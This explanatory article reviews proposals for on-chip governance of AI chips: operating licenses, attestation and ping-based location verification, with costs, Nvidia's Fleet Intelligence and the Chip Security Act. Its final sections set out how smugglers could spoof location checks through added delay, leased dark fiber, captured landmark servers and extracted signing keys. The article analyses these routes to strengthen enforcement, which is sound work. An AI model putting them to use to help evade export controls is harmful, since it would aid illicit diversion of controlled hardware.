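# The "Secure, Governable Chips" report and proposals to verify the location of AI chips

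## What the 2024 report proposed

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are the data-center processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and other countries of concern. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. It can refuse an export license, but it has no direct way to see where a chip goes after the sale. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made in other countries, and one may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor to a reseller before it reaches its user. At each sale, the chip could be diverted, meaning moved to a country or user not allowed to have it.

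BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on overseas buyers, but it misses a lot. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 piece by Emily Tavenner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Any such estimate is uncertain. The firm evidence comes from US indictments and investigative journalists, who have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, and it sets only a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, said the hidden part of the trade might be 50% or 90% of the whole, so the true total could be two or ten times what investigators have found.

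Older evidence is about as imprecise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gathered reports from six news outlets in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Taken together, the reports suggest that between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. In one reported case, an order of smuggled servers contained 2,400 H100s and was worth $120 million, or about $50,000 a chip.

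CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on January 8, 2024. Fist and Withers worked at CNAS, and Aarne was a consultant at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), CNAS's partner on the project. They introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanism" for a secure feature in a chip, or in hardware attached to it, that helps verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. They saw export controls as the near-term application and thought the same features could later support domestic rules or international agreements on the training of large AI models.

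### Verification and operating licenses

One of the report's two main tools is verification, in which a chip's user makes a claim about what the chip is doing and somebody else can check it. The claim might be about how much computation or which dataset a training run used. This mattered in January 2024 because a recent White House executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain size, and a hardware-backed report would give the government a figure it could trust without the developer having to hand over its data. The report explicitly opposed secret monitoring and back doors.

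An operating license is a key that the chip's holder must renew periodically for the chip to keep working. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue it, much as a software company issues product keys. "Secure, Governable Chips" describes two cases for refusing renewal: when the owner is found to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, and when the user refuses a check that the law requires. The license terms could in principle cover much more than smuggling. Fist told Wired that a protocol could allow a company to deploy a model only after the model had scored above a threshold on, for example, a safety evaluation (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

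Licensing could help enforce export controls because smuggling would require continued deception. At present, a smuggler has to deceive people only once, on the way to the buyer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a follow-up proposal, would license chips through firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip). A stolen chip would soon stop working, and the holder of a smuggled chip would have to file false license applications for as long as it ran. If an inspector visited the declared site and found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing their licenses.

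### The example design

To show that all this could fit together, the authors sketched an architecture around a security module, a protected part of the chip that holds keys and can stop the rest of the chip from running. It works roughly like this:

1. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date.
2. Where the rules call for a license, it checks that the chip has a current one, issued for that particular chip.
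3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.
4. If both succeed, the chip runs, and the approved firmware can enforce limits on its use and answer questions from outside about its state.

Attackers will find bugs in any firmware, and an owner who wants to escape a rule has every reason to keep an old, buggy version. The first step makes the old version stop working, so the owner has to install the patch.

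Step 4 depends on attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity or of the software it runs. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and vouches for a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running, combines it with the random number and signs the result. The verifier checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. The random number prevents anyone from recording a valid response and replaying it later.

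Attestation alone establishes only which chip and software are present. For checking claims about private data, the report proposes using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a section of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from whoever administers it. For example, a developer and a regulator could agree on a program that adds up the computation in a training run. The developer would run it inside the TEE on its own records. The regulator would receive the total and an attestation that the agreed program produced it, without seeing the records.

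CNAS pointed out that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia were already selling chips with many of the necessary features in 2024. iPhones use these features to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Nvidia's H100 AI chip had its own TEE, part of a feature Nvidia calls confidential computing, which extends the protected environment from the server's main processor to the AI chip. Customers then have to check both processors, so engineers from Intel and Nvidia combined the two attestations in a single service, which Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues describe. By June 2026, Intel's documentation (Intel 2026) also covered the B200, a later Nvidia chip.

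Chips in 2024 had only some parts of the architecture. The authors thought that moderate development effort would probably close most of the gaps, but that physical security would be harder.

### When the attacker owns the chip

Commercial confidential computing protects a customer who rents a machine from intruders and from the machine's operator. In export enforcement, the suspect is the operator, who has the chip in his own building, as much time as he likes, and possibly a well-equipped laboratory. Commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand attacks under those conditions, and "Secure, Governable Chips" conceded that companies would have to harden them before anyone relied on them. If an attacker extracts a chip's secret key, attestations signed with that key can no longer be trusted.

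The amount of hardening a chip needs depends on who holds it, so the report considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The names suggest that the settings differ in how much the holder fears getting caught. A cloud company with a reputation to protect might cut corners but won't physically tamper with its servers. A covert adversary will tamper if it can do so without being detected. An openly adversarial holder, such as a state that has already decided to break the rules, doesn't mind being found out.

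The report's staged rollout makes sense given that scale. In the short term, manufacturers would send exported chips firmware updates with an early version of the operating license, tied to the terms of the export license. The next step would be to make chips "tamper-evident", so that any attempt to open or alter one leaves a mark the attacker cannot remove. That can be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would move toward full "tamper-proofing", where the attack itself fails and inspections matter less. Only tamper-proofing is much use against an openly hostile holder who will not let inspectors in.

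Later work has mostly borne out the worry about firmware. The 2024 firmware proposal estimated that a proof of concept would take about 3 months and a more robust version 6, though it acknowledged that the estimate was rough. But *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warned that such schemes could be defeated by a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure, and proposed thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for authorization separately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. Aarne himself moved toward a different layout in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), where he and Petrie discuss a separate "guarantee processor" on the device that would make verifiable claims about the AI chip's past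 and future behavior.

Ansari also argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard for governance in general, comparing it to the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect cheating, not make it physically impossible. That seems right for a treaty whose members accept inspections, but it is less reassuring for smuggled chips because inspectors have to find them first.

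### How long it would take

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years of technical work. Ansari says they also estimated "a further 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment" after development. The report's summary does not include that figure, and its only estimate for development and deployment together is "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case". Ansari also applies the estimate of 18 months to 4 years to circuits that count a chip's computations, whereas the summary applies it to tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing. The further 4 years are therefore safer to cite as Ansari's reading than as a finding of the report.

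An independent estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is shorter, at 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new chips with stronger security, the paper gives 2 to 5 years, including the time for them to make up most of the world's stock. Whichever estimate is closer, the delay matters because a mechanism added to next year's chips does not cover chips made this year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that manufacturers are meanwhile making growing numbers of chips without these features.

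### The recommendations, and the bargain behind them

The report made six recommendations:

- The White House should issue an executive order setting up a working group, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get on-chip mechanisms into all export-controlled data-center AI chips.
- The Commerce Department should offer chip designers "advance export market commitments", which are promises about future access to foreign markets in return for specified security features.
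- NIST should coordinate and support research that outside laboratories can do, for instance on tamper-proof enclosures.
- The Commerce and Homeland Security departments should create flexible export licenses, which depend on a chip's security features and its destination, and pay outsiders to look for flaws. A public prize for breaking the security of current AI chips would be a good start.
- The State and Commerce departments should work out common standards with allies, above all Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.
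- Chip firms should start early on the security features.

The plan's main economic incentive is a set of market commitments. Commerce might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or might relax its presumption of denial (the policy of refusing licenses by default) for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost no public money. Export restrictions had already cost chip firms so much revenue that the firms had reason to do a lot of engineering to regain access to the lost markets.

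*Secure, Governable Chips* also argues that on-chip mechanisms could let the government replace broad export controls with narrower ones. According to the report, export controls must be broad to be effective, but broad controls hurt American firms, alienate partner countries and encourage foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. If a chip stopped working in the wrong hands, officials could target particular users and uses without restricting other trade. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* likewise argues that this approach would let American firms keep their foreign markets and improve security without extra government spending.

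The report's concessions mean that most of that benefit would come later. The only tool available in the short term was the firmware license, which the report recommended as an extra precaution on exports that were already going ahead to places with a high risk of diversion. The license would not replace any existing control. The report also called for substantial testing before anyone relied on the mechanisms in harder settings such as exports to China, plus a system for tracking who owns each chip and, where required, physical inspections. The mechanisms could therefore justify lifting a ban only once the hardest engineering was finished and an ownership registry, which did not yet exist, was in place.

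The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published a critique by Andreas Schumacher called *Trusted Chips*. He argued that "trusted chip" had become a label for too many goals, from export control to cybersecurity to trade protection, and that governments would do better to improve the tools they already have for each. His best-known figure concerns a segment that makes up 70 to 80% of the semiconductor market and includes sensors and power components. Security features, he wrote, are technically infeasible for much of it. This does not apply to the CNAS proposal, which is about data-center AI chips, because those have ample computing power for security functions. Schumacher mentions governable AI chips only in passing. He is also not quite consistent on exports, since he notes a suggestion that trusted chips could help verify compliance but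 later writes that the concept is not among the proposed solutions.

Two of his questions do apply, though. The first is how much certainty counts as success. He suggests that an export control agency might be content with 95% compliance, while a defense buyer would want more. A narrower export rule needs an answer because it accepts some leakage in exchange for trade, but the report's three settings describe attackers without specifying a tolerable failure rate. The second question is who pays. The CNAS answer is that market access compensates the chip designer. The buyer, however, gets a chip that a foreign government may be able to switch off, and some buyers may prefer a supplier whose chips have no such switch. Mistakes would also harm honest buyers. If a faulty license check stopped one chip in a thousand on a given day, a cluster of 10,000 would lose ten, and a large training run may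 need every chip at once.

Not all the chips that reach China illicitly come from American designers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* (2025) recounts an allegation that the Chinese technology firm Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A security module in Nvidia's products would not prevent this. The CNAS plan covers such cases only if every allied manufacturer requires these modules in all cutting-edge AI chips, including those it makes for other designers.

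### What the report contains about location

Location verification means checking a chip's location in a way that its holder cannot easily falsify. It later advanced further in policy than any other part of this program, but the summary of *Secure, Governable Chips* does not mention it. The summary's examples of verification are about computation and training data.

The full report briefly discusses location verification. An unsigned technical outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites pages 11 and 12 for the idea. A blog post, *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, credits "a recent report" from CNAS with a mechanism in which a trusted server times a chip's reply and uses the speed of light to limit how far away the chip can be. The post does not name the report, but it is probably *Secure, Governable Chips*, because the post's author took his measurements in September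 2024, before CNAS (2024) published a December primer that also covers the subject.

Brass and Aarne made the detailed case later in 2024 in a separate paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which has the same title as IAPS's unsigned outline. They compared timing with satellite positioning and other methods, and examined how an adversary might cheat. They also cited the CNAS report for linking its two ideas, so that a chip that cannot prove where it is could lose its license to operate.

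## How to check a chip's location by timing its replies

The difficulty of a location check depends on what it has to prove. It is hard to confirm that a chip is at a particular address, or to find a chip that could be anywhere in the world, but export enforcement needs much less. Brass and Aarne point out in their IAPS paper that it is very useful for a regulator to know just that a chip is not in a restricted country, such as China or Russia. For a chip in Australia, an estimate that is off by 1,000 km is accurate enough to show this.

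GPS can be accurate to about 3 meters, but a receiver works out its position from unencrypted radio signals, and anyone who controls the building can feed it false ones. One group of researchers did this with about $200 of equipment. Another used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Military GPS has encryption, but civilians can't use it. Reception is also poor inside a data center full of metal.

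Internet addresses, Wi-Fi names and cell towers give a rough position, but they are no more trustworthy, because a virtual private network or another relay can make a device appear to be somewhere else. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration of this that cost less than $120.

The chosen method is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a server. Its error ranges from about 10 km to 1,000 km, so it is far less precise than GPS. Its advantage is that a smuggler cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

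### From time to distance

A landmark server is a trusted machine in a known place. As in attestation, the server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and records the round-trip time, from sending the number to receiving the reply. Because the server does the timing, the chip doesn't need a trusted clock.

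Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, so the ordinary processor (CPU) in the same machine handles the network connection for them. IAPS's outline specifies that the CPU must only relay messages the AI chip has signed. If the CPU could copy the AI chip's signing key, the holder could leave the CPU in an approved country and ship the AI chip elsewhere. The owner also has to let the landmark servers through the data center's firewall, which would normally block them.

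The server then converts the time into a distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and through a vacuum at about 300. The measured time sets an upper bound on the chip's distance because the message had to cover that distance twice and could not travel faster than light. Congestion, detours and slow equipment can only lengthen that time, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. Detours are common. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km apart, that might travel 11,050 km by way of Munich and Helsinki.

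The measured reply time also includes the time the chip spends signing. At fiber speed, each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the bound. Engineers could measure the signing time in advance and subtract it, but the bound would then hold only if nobody could make the chip sign faster.

Any delay in a reply raises the calculated upper limit on the chip's distance, so the fastest of several replies gives the tightest limit. The IAPS outline suggests sending about 20 pings in a row and keeping only the shortest time.

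Brass and Aarne work through two cases with a landmark in Osaka, using real ping times between data centers. In one, a Japanese company installs its chip in Tokyo. The one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the chip is at most 4.665 × 200 = 933 km from Osaka. (The paper prints the speed as 200,000 in this step, which is in km per second. For a time in milliseconds, it should be 200.) No part of China is that close to Osaka, so the chip can't be there. Part of North Korea is, but Brass and Aarne thought its internet connections were too poor for a chip there to reply so quickly.

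In the other case, the company resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the bound to 4,848 km, which covers most of China. That is more than three times the true distance, since Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. The chip could still be in Japan behind a very slow connection, so the reply does not prove smuggling, but it gives an investigator a reason to check.

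The Tokyo result depends on which speed the regulator uses. Signals in ordinary internet cables travel at fiber speed, but a radio or laser link could in principle be faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a limit based on that speed holds against any adversary. But at that speed the same 4.665 ms reply gives a bound of about 1,400 km. Shanghai falls just inside it, so the regulator can no longer rule out that the chip is there.

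### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when a chip is where it should be but fails to prove it. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases if distances are calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum. This was their impression rather than a measured rate, but South Korea's geography shows how it could be true.

Seoul is about 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea. A landmark in Seoul can therefore show that a chip is outside China only if the round trip takes less than 3.9 ms, assuming signals travel at fiber speed, or 2.6 ms, assuming vacuum speed. The median round trip between Microsoft's Azure cloud regions around Seoul and Busan was 10 ms in the month to June 19, 2024. At fiber speed, a chip with that round-trip time could be up to 1,000 km away, so a landmark in Seoul could not rule out that a chip in Busan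 was in China.

Even a perfectly straight fiber would only partly help. Busan is about 325 km from Seoul, so light in the fiber would take 3.25 ms to get there and back, which meets the fiber limit but not the vacuum limit. If the regulator also wants to exclude North Korea, whose border is about 38 km from Seoul, the fiber limit drops to 0.38 ms.

Some routes are much worse than this. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far away.

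Repeating the test helps when a delay is temporary, but not when it comes from a cable that follows an indirect route. IAPS's outline recommends comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only if they are consistently suspicious. Investigators could then examine the network path or consult the internet provider before opening a formal case.

The outline also proposes calibration. Landmarks would ping one another at known distances and fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the observations fall within it. On slow local networks this gives much tighter estimates than the speed of light does, but the bound is only statistical, because the other 5% of observations came from farther away. A regulator who relies on it will clear more chips whose reported locations are true, and may also clear a few whose reported locations are false.

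### Where to put the landmarks, and what they cost

A more dependable remedy is to put a landmark closer to the chip. Osaka and Tokyo are about 400 km apart, so the 9.33 ms round trip between them works out to roughly 43 km of distance per millisecond, less than half the theoretical maximum. On similar connections, a Seoul landmark with a limit of 3.9 ms could verify chips up to about 170 km away. Busan is farther than that and would need its own landmark.

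Brass and Aarne apply the same reasoning to the whole world. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only a few landmarks, since most chips there are far from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, one landmark might cover only a single city or subregion. They expected several dozen landmarks in total to be enough. IAPS's outline suggests renting the landmark machines from cloud companies, in data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

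Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, proposes putting the landmark inside the data center. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) described a trusted module on the data center's network that challenges each chip in turn. If a chip returns its signature within 10 microseconds, it can be at most 1.5 km away, even if the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. He thought that a locked-down iPhone with a fiber connection could check a site with 100,000 chips.

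This would get rid of nearly all the false alarms that come from internet routing, but the chip would have to sign its reply within the 10-microsecond limit. A chip that took one millisecond to sign would take 100 times the limit. Foster said that the chips would need to sign rapidly but gave no measured time for any current model. Somebody also has to know where the module is, and Foster would rely on the phone's communication with satellites for this. That brings back some of the trouble with GPS, but only for one guarded device per site instead of every chip.

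For the ordinary internet version, Brass and Aarne tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty servers for three years would then cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million. Their overall estimate of under $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years is therefore plausible for a small network. The itemized costs cover only servers, data-center fees and maintenance, and leave out writing the firmware, calibrating the network and paying investigators to follow up on the chips it flags.

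A newer estimate is much higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It cites Brass and Aarne for these costs, but that paper does not give the annual range. At $6,500 a server, $2.5 million would pay for nearly 400 landmarks, so the two estimates may assume very different networks. More ambitious claims about location need more servers. IAPS's outline cites research that located devices to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

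Even the top of the newer range, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy only about 250 H100s at the price in the smuggled order that CNAS described, roughly $50,000 each.

### Whether existing chips can do it

Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips already have security modules, and Brass and Aarne thought a firmware update could probably let these modules answer a landmark's challenge. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be in use within about a year. They also note that a chip can't be checked until somebody installs it, because a chip in a crate or warehouse has no power or network connection.

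Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, but they do not name the builder or give any measurements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports requiring such checks, also says that working H100 prototypes exist. Avellar and Grunewald's report is decent evidence that an H100 can sign and return a timed challenge, but it does not help in judging how often a chip would fail the check even though it is where its owner says it is.

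Nvidia has since built its own version, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as software that data-center operators could choose to install. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software infers a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and described it as a way for operators to monitor their chips' health and inventory. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

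The industry was more doubtful in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks. It called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Technology and semiconductor trade associations have also argued that the technology should first be "validated at a global deployment scale." The Action Fund reasonably called this a Catch-22, since testing a system at that scale requires deploying it. A trial in a few countries could still measure false alarms before any chip's license depended on the result.

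Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia was less doubtful in private. MIT Technology Review published his account on November 12, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster is therefore the only source for the claim, and he wants the bill to pass, though he has also designed computer chips.

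The magazine thought the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. But the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop." If the quotation is accurate, Foster's story is less of a revelation. It is also consistent with Nvidia having offered such software for most of a year.

Nvidia's public position on the software's purpose changed quickly that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) recounts that in October, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company answered that known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI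 chips) outside the United States. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the aim was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion."

By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. It combines communication timing with other server data to judge whether chips are at authorized sites (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

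With that many chips covered, the basic technique is hard to call infeasible. The objection that it is untested is stronger, because until the announcement customers installed the software by choice, and people who volunteer to show where their chips are make an easy test. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is precise enough to tell Tokyo from Shanghai, but it leaves almost no margin between Seoul and the North Korean border.

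## How the check can be deceived, and what it would still catch

A landmark server can check only how long a chip's reply took and whether someone with the chip's secret key signed it. A smuggler can cheat by tampering with the timing, taking over the server or copying the key. He can also keep the chip off the internet, or leave it in a permitted country and rent it to a customer who could not legally buy it.

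### Slower replies

Anyone who controls a data center can slow its replies by sending traffic by a longer route or holding each message for a few milliseconds. Whether this helps them depends on the regulator's rule. Under a hard time limit, like the one for Seoul, extra delay only widens the circle in which the chip could be, so a chip that would have passed is flagged. IAPS's outline therefore concludes that virtual private networks, proxies and added delay cannot defeat the check.

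A looser rule would pass any chip whose declared address falls inside the circle. Brass and Aarne give the example of a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, but installed by its owner in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave about 100 km away. A little extra delay produces a circle that covers both cities, so the chip passes.

Delay does more damage to systems that estimate a position by combining distances from several landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite attacks by Gill and colleagues (2010) that moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and shorter moves were more likely to go unnoticed. To choose the false position, the attacker has to know where the landmarks are and delay each one's messages by a different, consistent amount. Brass and Aarne thought a determined state could do this but would rarely need to, as long as it could get chips registered within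 a few hundred kilometers of where it wanted them. A South African buyer with chips registered in Canada could not rely on nearby registration, and a delay long enough to make both countries plausible would itself be suspicious.

Export enforcement doesn't require an estimate of a chip's position, so a regulator can avoid most of this deception by relying only on the hard limit on the chip's distance. A smuggler could then succeed only if nobody followed up when the chip was flagged.

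### Faster replies

A smuggler can avoid the internet's detours and congestion by leasing dark fiber, which is spare optical cable, for private use. Brass and Aarne very roughly estimated the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk, which implies 78 miles (about 125 km) of cable.

Light covers that distance and back in 1.25 ms. Suppose the regulator has calibrated its limit to ordinary connections such as the one between Osaka and Tokyo, where each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 43 km. It will conclude that the chip is within 54 km of Gdansk and so cannot be in Kaliningrad.

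If the regulator calculates with the full speed of light in fiber instead, the same reply gives a limit of 125 km and the chip fails. Dark fiber can therefore defeat only limits that assume ordinary internet speeds. To beat the fiber limit, the smuggler would need a nearly straight radio or laser link, which could in principle make the round trip in 0.67 ms, though converting the signal at each end would use up some of the third of a millisecond saved. If the regulator calculates with the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip fails even with that link.

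The stricter limits also exclude more chips that belong to honest owners. The table applies each limit to a landmark in Gdansk that has to rule out Kaliningrad as a chip's location. It assumes that honest owners have connections like the one between Osaka and Tokyo.

| Speed the regulator assumes | Round trip must be under | Honest chips pass within | What could beat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
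| Ordinary internet | 2.3 ms | 100 km | Dark fiber |
| Light in fiber | 1 ms | 43 km | A nearly straight radio or laser link |
| Light in a vacuum | 0.67 ms | 29 km | No link of any kind |

A landmark covers about a twelfth as much area with the vacuum limit as with the calibrated limit. Compliant chips in the area left uncovered will set off false alarms unless the regulator pays for more landmarks.

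The cost won't deter a serious smuggler. The Kaliningrad line costs at most an estimated $1.4 million a year, a little over 1% of the $120 million order of smuggled servers that CNAS described. Many likely adversaries already lease dark fiber and could add this traffic for almost nothing. However, internet providers' records and tools that list the relay points on a route may reveal that the messages took an unusual path.

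Faster replies can also cause errors in a system that estimates positions. If the landmarks are unevenly spread, the estimate probably moves toward the densest group, and the system assigns higher confidence to the wrong answer. Brass and Aarne found no published calculation of how large this effect could be, because earlier researchers had mostly assumed that nobody would use a private line.

### Captured landmarks

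The speed of light offers no protection against an attacker who breaks into a landmark server, because they can make it report any times they like. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

A hard limit could be easier to beat in this way than a position estimate. If one quick reply to one landmark is enough to clear a chip, the attacker only needs to capture that landmark. The regulator could require two or three landmarks to agree, but each would have to be close to the chip, which raises the cost in places like Seoul. IAPS's outline recommends a method by Sheng and colleagues (2024) that stays accurate when an attacker controls some fraction of the landmarks. The outline also suggests running the timing software in protected enclaves that can attest to what they are running.

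Brass and Aarne worry most about landmarks that an adversary can physically reach. Landmark servers inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but the Chinese military could tamper with the hardware, and export enforcement doesn't need that precision.

### Copied keys

If a smuggler copies a chip's secret key, the precautions against faster replies no longer help. He can put the key in a cheap computer in Tokyo and send the AI chip to Shanghai. The computer will sign every challenge correctly and reply on time, even under the vacuum limit, because it is in Tokyo. Timing a signature shows where the key is, so it can locate the chip only if the key has never left the chip.

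Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to Nvidia's chips could extract the keys with focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes. Each chip should have its own key, so the smuggler of 2,400 chips would have to extract 2,400 keys, unless he found a flaw that made them easier to extract.

Tee and Happel instead propose recognizing a chip by its physical behavior, since manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they do so. That order varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A random number, called a seed, sets which threads take part and how long they wait, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The manufacturer or regulator would record each chip's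 fingerprints for many secret seeds before sale. Landmarks would later send a seed they had not used before, so the chip's holder could not replay an old answer.

They tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented from a cloud provider. They ran each of two seeds ten times on every chip, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

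The result is good for picking one chip out of 24, but a regulator would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel also say that somebody still has to test whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel and change temperature. Timing is a harder problem, and because of it the method can so far help identify a chip but not locate one. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough at fiber speed to hide a move of 2,900 km.

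Neighboring chips could also regularly confirm one another's presence, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* (2026) describes. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group. This would help against somebody who skims a few servers from a large order, but not if the entire order went to China.

### Silent chips and rented chips

A smuggler may not need to fake anything if he can unplug the network cable. A cluster can train a model without an internet connection, and some legitimate data centers are "air-gapped", or kept offline for security. Chips in transit or storage do not reply either. A chip that has stopped replying could therefore be smuggled, broken, resold or in storage, and timing cannot distinguish these cases.

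An operating license would discourage skipping checks, because a chip that missed them would stop working. But the chip would have to track how long ago it last passed. Ordinary timing checks can rely on the server's clock, whereas Brass and Aarne note that a chip that locks itself may need a trustworthy clock of its own.

Many older chips may be unable to take part in the check. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the attestation used by its Fleet Intelligence tool works only on Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin generation. That excludes the H100s in the 2024 smuggling cases.

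Remote rental is a larger gap because the chip's reported location is true. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. The chip's distance from a landmark is the same in both cases. The problem can arise even in the United States, as CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

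This is a reason to have a separate rule for cloud companies, though Tech Policy Press takes it as a reason to doubt the whole idea. The United States now has such a rule, a Commerce Department regulation that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Nvidia has said that it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide. Enforcing them requires checking who the customers are. Location checks still matter, because without them a restricted user could get the same computing power by smuggling chips. IAPS's outline also treats rented chips, and chips that China makes for itself, as problems for other kinds of enforcement.

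### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would list each chip's identity, buyer and intended location. Brass and Aarne think it would make large-scale spoofing much harder, because smugglers would need chips registered close to where they meant to use them. The Kaliningrad trick, for example, depends on having a supply of chips registered around Gdansk. A registry would also give investigators someone to contact when a chip stops responding, and a record of its past reply times. If those times suddenly change, somebody may have moved the chip, although a new network connection could have the same effect.

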